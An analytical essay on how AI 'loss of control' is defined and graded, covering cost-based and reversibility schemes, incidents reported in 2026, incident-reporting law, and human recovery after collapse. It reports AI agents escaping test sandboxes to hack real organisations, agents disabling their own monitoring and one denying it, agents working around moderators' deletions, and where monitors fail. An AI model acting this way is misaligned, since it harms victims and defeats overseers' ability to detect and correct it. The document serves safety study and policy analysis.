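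They use economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and convert dollars into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The lowest boundary comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how much damage makes an event nationally significant. The threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjust for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.146, so the score is 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62.

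Events below this line are Deviations, which cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. One example is the coding agent that deleted a company's database. Events above the line are Bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. The top category, Strict loss of control, is maximally severe and permanent. Its boundary is existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no figure for this in the literature, so they drew that boundary only for illustration.

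The table lists their cost estimates, with scores from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score on both axes | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals money and bribes people to approve its work | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems running power grids cause blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
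| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security system locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated economy they had come to depend on | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| A pandemic kills about 30 per cent of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
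| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

None of the 12 is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control", as researchers use it, does not cover events below the national threshold. Although the EU code's wording could literally cover such events, they argue that it probably shouldn't, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the EU market. For the rest of their report they use "loss of control" only for the Bounded and Strict degrees, even though their scheme also counts Deviation as a degree of loss of control.

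The evidence for this inference is weak. Researchers who write about the dangers of future AI have little reason to write about a deleted database, so a sample of their scenarios would contain few small events whatever the term meant. The threshold could also have been lower, since the same US assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to power stations would exceed that threshold but still be a Deviation.

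### One estimate for two axes

Stix and colleagues give each scenario the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so every point on their plot lies on a diagonal line. They consider this acceptable because harm that takes longer to stop usually costs more, and they cite studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. That holds within one kind of event, as when a ten-day blackout costs more than a one-day blackout of the same area. Across different kinds of event it can fail, since a one-day war can cost more than a minor nuisance lasting ten years. Because both axes use the same number, the plot cannot show a loss that is severe but brief, or mild but lasting.

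Some of their scenarios show the problem. In the email assistant scenario, people take years to notice what the assistant is doing to them. Stix and colleagues assume that it gives 2.74 million more American adults an anxiety disorder, but they count only one year of extra medical costs. Counting ten years would raise the score from 66 to 73 on both axes, although no more people would be ill at any one time. In another scenario, shutting down the automated economy leads to "decades of economic dislocation", but the estimate uses only the fall in world output over the first three years of the Great Depression. The researchers call this figure extremely conservative.

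Stranger still, the theft scenario has the lowest persistence score of the 12. In it, the AI system copies itself to other computers, bribes people to accept whatever it produces, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it, which sounds very hard to interrupt. The score is low because the sum it steals is small compared with the cost of a war.

Later authors have interpreted the scheme in different ways. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, read it as a grid in which Bounded losses have high severity and low persistence, while Strict losses are high on both. This reading fits poorly with the original scheme, because Stix and colleagues describe Bounded losses as difficult to contain and plot no point with high severity and low persistence. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026),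 in *Signals in the Noise*, treat the three degrees as a scale of severity alone and add time as a separate dimension, so that a gradual erosion of human influence can also count as loss of control.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They accept that cost may not be the perfect measure and suggest that health or wellbeing might serve instead. Their list of open questions begins with research on scenarios that are severe but not persistent, or persistent but not severe. They also warn that none of the boundaries is exact and that an event can cascade from one degree into the next. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the work, calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The three degrees are probably best used as a vocabulary, without the scores.

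### Permanent losses that people survive

The verbal description of Strict loss is ambiguous too. In one passage, Stix and colleagues describe it as harm from which no future action would let society recover, which could include permanent AI rule over living people. Elsewhere, including in the executive summary, they limit it to human extinction. The first passage also changes the test from whether people can stop the chain of events to whether they can ever undo the harm.

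All four Strict scenarios on the plot end in extinction. Their cost is the average of $600 trillion, from an older calculation that values each life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world. Neither figure would help estimate the cost of a future in which people and their wealth survive but AI systems make the decisions.

Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain for their method. Even so, two of the four extinction points come from arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines "permanent disempowerment" as humanity being permanently unable to determine its own future, and adds that extinction is its most likely form. Joseph Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to disempowering humans. Stix and colleagues record both arguments as extinction, which narrows claims about power to claims about death. They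 acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, which may distort the sample, and leave open how to quantify disempowerment that people survive.

### Gruetzemacher's scheme

Ross Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, adopts the 2026 Report's definition, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He first divides losses of control by which of these applies. Losses that are impossible to reverse would last indefinitely, but they need not end in extinction or even catastrophe. People could survive them, in outcomes ranging from dystopia to a world in which humanity no longer matters.

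Gruetzemacher divides only the extremely costly cases further. In an adversarial loss, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental loss, people lose control for structural reasons, for instance because they have depended on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without it, or because many AI systems react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. This division differs from the one between active and passive loss, since a sudden chain reaction between AI systems can be accidental even if nobody gradually gave up control.

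The division exists because an adversary adapts to whatever people do, while an accident usually stops once people separate the systems that are driving each other. Uuk and colleagues similarly consider it harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is only unpredictable. This seems right for sudden events. It is less clear for slow dependence, where no system resists correction but people may have no other way to run a hospital or a bank.

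Three severity classes then match incidents to responses. Class 0 incidents call for local measures that affect at most one data centre. Class 1 incidents justify serious restrictions on critical infrastructure, and Class 2 incidents justify an emergency shutdown of much of it, which could itself harm billions of people. For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic safeguards that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against an adversary, officials would authorise stronger measures step by step and keep each in place until they had verified that relaxing it was safe.

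Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between containing a system, removing the threat it still poses, and repairing the damage. Persistence, as Apollo Research uses the term, mainly concerns the first two. In his view, a good recovery must restore services and also leave humanity able to change course. He would consider a recovery inadequate if it concentrated power, for instance in one general who commanded the AI systems.

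The scheme has gaps at both ends. It divides only the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental, so it has no category for a permanent accidental loss. Yet one of Gruetzemacher's accidental cases, a society that cannot collectively decide to switch off its AI systems, might be permanent. At the mild end, Class 0 includes events that developers can stop trivially and without help. He also lists a condition called "sub-LOC", in which people still have a straightforward way to regain full control. Neither fits a definition that requires recovery to be extremely costly.

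One of Gruetzemacher's examples suggests where the confusion comes from. An AI agent in a data centre creates and spreads malware, and people detect the agent and shut it down. The malware may do great damage, but regaining control of the agent is easy. He seems to count the damage from the incident along with the difficulty of regaining control.

### Preparation can change what is impossible

Gruetzemacher claims that societies can act before a loss of control to make reversing it "extremely costly" rather than "impossible". An AI system can take permanent control only if it has a route to a decisive advantage. Drawing on work at RAND, he argues that even a superintelligent system would face physical and mathematical limits, and that people can design safeguards based on those limits without having to outwit it. For example, large power plants could have a physical shutdown that people control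 and no cyberattack can bypass. An AI system would then need less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it. If it took over anyway, people could still regain control, though doing so might be ruinous.

Suppose the same AI system seizes the power grids of two countries. One country has kept manual controls, and its government ends the takeover, but doing so leaves the country without electricity for a month. The other has removed its manual controls, and its people never regain control. The loss is extremely costly to reverse in the first country and impossible to reverse in the second. Whether recovery is possible therefore depends on the society as well as the AI system, so an evaluator cannot determine it by testing only the AI system.

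A loss can also become harder to reverse without AI becoming any more capable. If a country closes its manual control rooms or stops training people to run them, a loss that used to be extremely costly to reverse may become impossible to reverse. Preparation can also mean that a loss no longer meets the 2026 definition. Gruetzemacher mentions reducing the cost of recovery further, from extreme to moderate, as a reasonable later goal. If a country achieved this, its number of losses of control could fall even if AI systems escaped as often as before. The country would be safer, but its statistics would no longer show how often AI systems escaped.

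The severity classes also depend on preparation. Gruetzemacher proposes restricting infrastructure only when an incident threatens about as much damage as the restrictions would cause. Stocks of food and medicine make a shutdown less harmful, so it is justified at a lower level of danger. The same incident could be Class 0 in a badly prepared country, where a shutdown would do more harm than the AI system, and Class 1 in a well-prepared one.

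It is uncertain how much preparation could achieve. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems that are secure today would withstand a superintelligent attacker. He wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and expects they would have to keep updating it. Many of the measures might have little effect unless most of the world adopted them. A manual switch is also of limited use if an AI system can persuade the person who operates it.

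These measures could reduce the chance that recovery is impossible, but people could seldom be sure that they had made recovery possible in a particular scenario. Before a takeover, officials would be relying on the ways of regaining control that they could identify. The Report's 2025 phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", raises the same difficulty, which the 2026 wording had seemed to avoid.

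Gruetzemacher holds that scenarios where recovery is impossible need investment in prevention but no plan for response or recovery. If officials wrongly put a scenario in that category and prepared no response, they could make recovery impossible themselves. It would be safer to plan a response even for cases that look hopeless.

Preparation might also affect whether an AI system attempts a takeover at all. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to deter attempts by making a takeover harder to plan. But he notes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take significant risks. In that case, better defences might lead to more failed attempts, though fewer successful ones.

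### The same scenarios in both schemes

The schemes agree fairly well about the security system that locks administrators out of American infrastructure. Hospitals and ports nearly stop working, and people eventually take the system offline, but recovery is slow. Under Stix and colleagues' scheme, this is a Bounded loss. Under Gruetzemacher's, it would be extremely costly and probably adversarial, because the system resists being shut down, even though its only goal is to provide perfect security.

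The schemes disagree about the case in which five million people die in one day before engineers cut a cable and regain control. At $50,000 a life, the value that Stix and colleagues use for deaths in a pandemic, the deaths alone cost $250 billion. Apollo Research's scheme therefore gives the event a score of 77 on both axes, making it a Bounded loss with fairly high persistence, even though cutting one cable ended it. Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 Report's definition, which excludes the event if read strictly. If he included it anyway, it would be Class 0 based on the measures needed to regain control, even though the deaths would have justified far stronger measures.

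If AI systems ruled permanently over people who lived comfortably, Gruetzemacher would call the situation impossible to reverse. His scheme doesn't divide that category further, so it classifies comfortable subjection and extinction the same way. Apollo Research's scheme could treat the case in three ways: as disempowerment, which is out of scope; as a Strict loss, if permanence matters most; or as having no cost to plot, if the economy does well. Taken literally, the dollar method would put permanent AI rule at the bottom of the scale, below the deleted database.

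### Grading the warning signs

Jess Whittlestone and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a framework in 2026. As Gruetzemacher describes it, they analyse loss of control through three conditions: misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Developers can try to test for this before anything has gone wrong, but it covers only one part of reversibility. The other part is whether people would still have the means to act against a system that refused.

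A further scheme, in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), grades evidence of danger from 0 to 5. The report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. At Level 1, researchers see signs such as deception or resistance to shutdown only in experiments. Level 2 involves isolated incidents in products that people use, and Level 3 involves repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. At Level 4, incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and attempts to correct the problem fail.

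Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use reversibility twice in their scheme. Part of their definition of loss of control is that operators can no longer return the system to an earlier safe state. They also set a threshold beyond which people cannot restore systems to safety without destructive measures. Preparation again partly determines whether a loss crosses this threshold, since a company with clean backups can restore a system that another company would have to destroy.

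Bollinger and colleagues group these levels with Apollo Research's three degrees as measures of severity, but one can change without the other. If the same small deception turns up in many products, the warning level rises even though no single incident has become worse or harder to reverse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on which level the world had reached by February 2026.

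## Whether losses that ended count: the incidents of 2026

When Bollinger and colleagues published their methods for detecting loss of control on 23 June 2026, they noted that nobody could yet check the methods against a real incident because none had been confirmed. AI models made by Anthropic had already broken into outside organisations' systems in January and April, and an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government data portal on 19 June. The companies found out weeks or months later. All of these episodes ended, so whether any of them counts as a loss of control depends largely on whether the definition requires permanence.

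### Four episodes

The largest episode began during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start to 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server. Agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but by 26 May some had also reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the messages. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests.

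By 8 July the agents had a message board and internet access again. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to a test, and later took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before the alert. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The agents had obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and had copied some private test material into a public dataset.

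This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three organisations, and its fuller assessment, published in September, adds a fourth incident. In each incident, a Claude model was taking a test that required it to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

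The runs ended in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data, deleted an account, and stopped when the company's system no longer responded. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. The repository's security system removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The model also got into a security company's database, and its run timed out while it was preparing another package. An internal research model attacked unrelated organisations, then recognised that one was a real company and stopped on its own.

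In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was broken. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's systems and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it reached the run's text limit.

Nobody stopped any of these runs, because nobody knew what was happening. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and identified three incidents the next day. The first search missed the January case, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else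 as severe.

The Australian breach was much shorter. According to government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal between about four and five in the morning on 19 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had earlier given the date as 18 July, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The agent retrieved some non-public data and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

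OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It emailed the Australian agency concerned on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first looked at the message a day and a half later. By then the agent was no longer active, but the agency still had to repair a weakness in the portal.

The last episode is two small cases from OpenAI's internal coding work. On 3 October an agent that was repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. In a case OpenAI discovered on 6 October, another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then told the user it had not. OpenAI published both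 cases on 20 October. It had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Neither account mentions any outside victim, but for a time people lacked information they relied on to notice misbehaviour.

### How the definitions classify them

The table uses three tests: a definition with no permanence condition, such as the UN panel's "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop"; the 2026 Report's wording; and a strict requirement that control can never be regained.

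| Episode | What ended it | No permanence condition | 2026 Report's wording | Strict condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May to July | OpenAI stopped the runs after an alert | Loss of control | Not a loss of control, unless the later pause in training counts as a cost of recovery | Not a loss of control |
| Four Claude incidents, from January | A time limit, a text limit, an unresponsive target and one model's own decision | Loss of control if "reliably" is taken seriously | Not a loss of control, since ending a run was easy | Not a loss of control |
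| Medicare portal, June | Nobody intervened during the breach | Loss of control if "reliably" is taken seriously | Not a loss of control | Not a loss of control |
| Weakened monitoring, October | OpenAI discovered the changes | Borderline, because people could still direct and stop the agents in other respects | Not a loss of control | Not a loss of control |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", though important in theory, did not affect how the incidents of 2026 are classified. The one doubtful entry concerns OpenAI's costs. After July, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. But most of that expense went toward preventing another incident rather than regaining control of the agents, and it does not seem extreme for a company of that size.

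The first column is less certain than it looks, because one could argue that Anthropic never lost the ability to stop the models. It could have ended any of the Claude runs at any moment if it had known about the intrusion. But this argument seems too generous, since a driver who has fallen asleep still has working brakes and is not in control of the car. If control requires being able to stop a system reliably, people have to find out in time that they should stop it, and in these runs they did not.

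Under Apollo Research's graded scheme, all four episodes would presumably be Deviations, since no damage anywhere near $1.4 billion has come to light. The warning levels of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are harder to apply. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by their institute, Ritika Verma says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could, in theory, still reverse the situation. By that test, the incidents of 2026 would be no higher than Level 3. But Verma also says that Level 4 may involve active concealment, real harm and a system that works against its safety mechanisms, and each of these appeared at some point during the year. A scheme that defines the boundary by reversibility but treats other features as signs of having crossed it can therefore give two answers for the same incident.

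### What people called them

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a task) than to a failure of alignment, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn this judgement. It now thought the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, which it called forms of misalignment. Neither judgement depends on how long an incident lasted or how easily people could end it.

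OpenAI came closest to calling one of these incidents a loss of control. It described the July breach as a "warning shot" that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but the same post refers to models approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". The word "real" suggests that OpenAI did not think the July breach quite qualified. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how, when researchers exposed another episode in September, OpenAI used the term "misalignment incidents" instead and conceded that there was no clear standard for reporting them.

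Governments described the incidents differently depending on their position. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, described it as "testing conducted by OpenAI", which makes it sound almost planned. Two months later, with an Australian portal affected, Prime Minister Albanese called the Medicare breach unacceptable (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The press often wrote of agents "going rogue" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), though Fried and Sabin (2026) used the drier "safety incidents" for the same disclosures in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Unusually, the UN panel treated an event that was already over as a matter of loss of control.

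*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what the agent did to avoid detection. It also has no permanence test, so a case that lasted a minute can score as high as one that lasted a month.

### What the law counts

A law that requires companies to report incidents has to cover events that people can reverse. If AI systems had taken power permanently, a report would be of little use, and there might be no agency to receive it. A company also has to report soon after it discovers an incident, usually before anyone can tell how it will end.

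California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, follows this logic. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". The second is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the statute sets the threshold for such risks at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

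Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute does not define "loss of control" or require it to be permanent. Under the clause on loss of control, a developer would have to report an agent that escaped for ten minutes and injured one person, but not one that escaped for a year and injured nobody.

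None of the four episodes of 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so that clause probably covers none of them. Breaking into another company's servers is not on the list either. The fourth kind of incident best matches the agent that removed its monitoring and denied it, though lawyers could dispute whether the denial was part of subverting the monitoring and whether a slip in a coding job demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, the Californian duty might not have covered the most serious breach of the year, though it arguably covered a small lie in a routine task. The drafters evidently cared about physical harm and the deception of developers, and did not use duration or reversibility to decide which incidents matter.

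The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its definition makes irreversibility a condition only for disruptions of critical infrastructure, which must be "serious and irreversible". Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations count whether or not the damage can be repaired. The code of practice gives companies two days to make a first report of an infrastructure disruption, which leaves little time to judge whether it is irreversible. Read literally, the infrastructure clause would leave out a two-day blackout that engineers ended, unless someone died or the damage was serious enough to count under another part of the definition.

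The code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the events of July much better than the Californian list does. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies to a test that was meant to stay in a laboratory but did not.

### Near miss or successful correction

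In a near miss, the causes of a disaster are present but something stops it in time. If the incidents of 2026 were near misses, they are evidence that a permanent loss is more likely than people had thought, because the same causes could act again with a worse result. The incidents could also be evidence that correction works, because companies discovered the problem, stopped the systems, told the victims and trained better models, and would presumably do so again.

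Facts support both readings. Two rival companies had similar failures within months of each other, so a one-off cause is unlikely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one of its model's training runs, and that training had rewarded them. Properly sealing off the tests would not have fully solved the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. In support of the other reading, most of these models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

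The two readings lead to different predictions about whether the systems resisted. The Claude models mostly did not resist. Anthropic replayed the transcripts with small changes and found that a reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. A firm note forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 every time. These results favour the optimistic reading, although an instruction seems to become less effective as a model continues working.

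OpenAI's agents are a harder case. They regained internet access after the security team had closed off earlier routes, but they were trying to solve their tasks and may not have known that anyone was opposing them. The opposition was clear on a German programming wiki that thousands of their messages had taken over. Fortune (2026) reported that when moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Whatever the motive, this was resistance to correction on a small scale. But in July some agents refused to join in, and OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent the final shutdown.

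Luck played a large part in detecting these incidents. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and OpenAI's alert came after the intrusion into Hugging Face was over. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes two more incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later. If any of these systems had been trying to make its position permanent, it would have had weeks to do so.

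Monitoring could replace some of that luck. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. However, a separate monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because it too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, so even a prompt alarm may come after the damage.

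The limits that ended the Claude runs might also have stopped a more capable system, because they did not depend on outwitting it. A time limit works however capable the model is, provided the model has not moved anything that matters outside the run, and Anthropic found no attempt by a model to copy itself out. The July agents, however, had a message board that let new agents continue what earlier ones had started, so ending a single run no longer ended the effort. Neither case was a permanent loss of control, but a system would need some similar way to continue beyond a single run if it were to survive being switched off.

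One model stopped on its own, but this is weaker evidence for correction than it seems. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further stretch of ten actions, the probability that it was still going after *n* stretches would be 0.945ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. In that case it would almost certainly stop eventually. But if the same disposition governed every choice, a model that carried on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

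Later models behave better on the whole, which suggests that correction is working. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, the original Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. However, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that people have also found Astra's reasoning harder to follow. The agent that removed its monitoring in October and denied having done so was also an Astra agent. The incidents are fairly good evidence that people could stop the systems of 2026 once they knew what was happening, but much weaker evidence that people would find out in time. Finding out in time matters more for a permanent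 loss, because a system that meant to keep control would have reason to hide until it was too late to stop it.

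## Whether humanity would recover from collapse or from rule by AI

If an AI system did hide until nobody could stop it, people would have lost control, but they might still regain it. Writers on AI risk often call the worst outcome "permanent disempowerment", which combines the question of whether humanity would lose the power to decide its own future with the question of whether that loss would be permanent. Two people who both put the chance of an AI takeover at one in ten can give very different estimates of the chance of permanent disempowerment if one expects humans to regain power within a few centuries and the other expects they never will.

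Humanity's chance of recovery depends largely on what it would be recovering from. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: one with no humans (extinction), one with no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one with a working civilisation stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). After a collapse, the survivors would be few and poor, but nobody would be trying to keep them that way. Under AI rule, the factories, libraries and power stations might still work, but the rulers could use them to stop people from regaining power.

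### Surviving a collapse

Humanity can recover from a collapse only if enough people survive it. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher and podcast host, began looking into whether they would after studying nuclear war. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, she recalls deciding that a nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, and then realising that she had no idea whether a collapse of civilisation would be as bad as extinction.

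In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Rodriguez considers three disasters of increasing severity and judges how likely each would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She uses "collapse" to mean that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and effective government, fail at the same time for more than six months.

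| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None to buildings, roads or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

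In the mildest case, she expects leftover food and supplies to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years. They could learn to farm in that time, and tens of millions could then live indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. More than a billion people probably live by subsistence farming already. But these skills are specific to a place. The more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied, but they died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit around them did.

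Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Her optimism about larger numbers is based partly on a calculation. Suppose that 8 million survivors live in separate groups, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all *n* groups die out is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 1 in 3,000 for 800 groups of 10,000 people, 45 per cent for 80 groups of 100,000, and 92 per cent for eight groups of a million. But the last two figures assume that a group the size of a city would almost certainly leave no survivors, which she finds implausible. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people.

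The calculation relies heavily on the groups' fates being independent. A drought might starve one group without affecting those on other continents, but a new disease might reach every group. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a single cause would kill all of them, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures would be too optimistic if the groups' fates were linked. The assumption of independence would fail altogether if an AI system were hunting the survivors, since it could look for every group and learn from each one it found. Her reasons for expecting people to survive a collapse therefore do not apply if the AI system that caused it is still active and hostile.

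### Rebuilding an industrial civilisation

Survivors who farm and hunt forever would not have recovered in the sense that matters to Ord. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks they would probably do better. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summary of the chapter on collapse in his book *What We Owe the Future*, considers a disaster that leaves 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike the people of 2500 BC, the survivors would have machines to take apart and libraries to read, and some would probably be engineers or chemists.

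The video also gives historical examples of recovery. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and Europe's population recovered in two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. Rome did not surpass its ancient peak population until the 1930s. All three are fairly weak evidence about a global collapse, because each place had neighbours who kept their skills and could trade or send help. No known disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so there is no example of a recovery without outsiders.

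Rodriguez has also estimated how long rebuilding would take if survivors lost both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so she expects people would invent it again. She is less sure about industry, which arose only once. Humans took about 250,000 years to reach a technological society the first time, and she expects leftover tools and knowledge to make rebuilding between 3 and 90 times as fast. Her best guess is that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000.

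She then compares these times with the risk of natural extinction, which she puts at 1 in 870,000 a year based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural threats. This gives a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering before a natural disaster kills everyone. The estimate assumes that people will recover if they survive long enough, but they might stagnate instead. Rodriguez later came to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

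Survivors' knowledge should help recovery a great deal. Lewis Dartnell, author of a book on restarting civilisation, says in the 80,000 Hours collection that some discoveries make sense as soon as someone explains them, so survivors could skip centuries of trial and error. For example, they could boil water to prevent disease without first having to discover germs. They would also know that aeroplanes and computers are possible, which no ancient inventor did. Written knowledge may not last, though. If nobody rebuilds within a lifetime, everyone who remembers how the old systems worked will have died, and their descendants may have trouble understanding the books.

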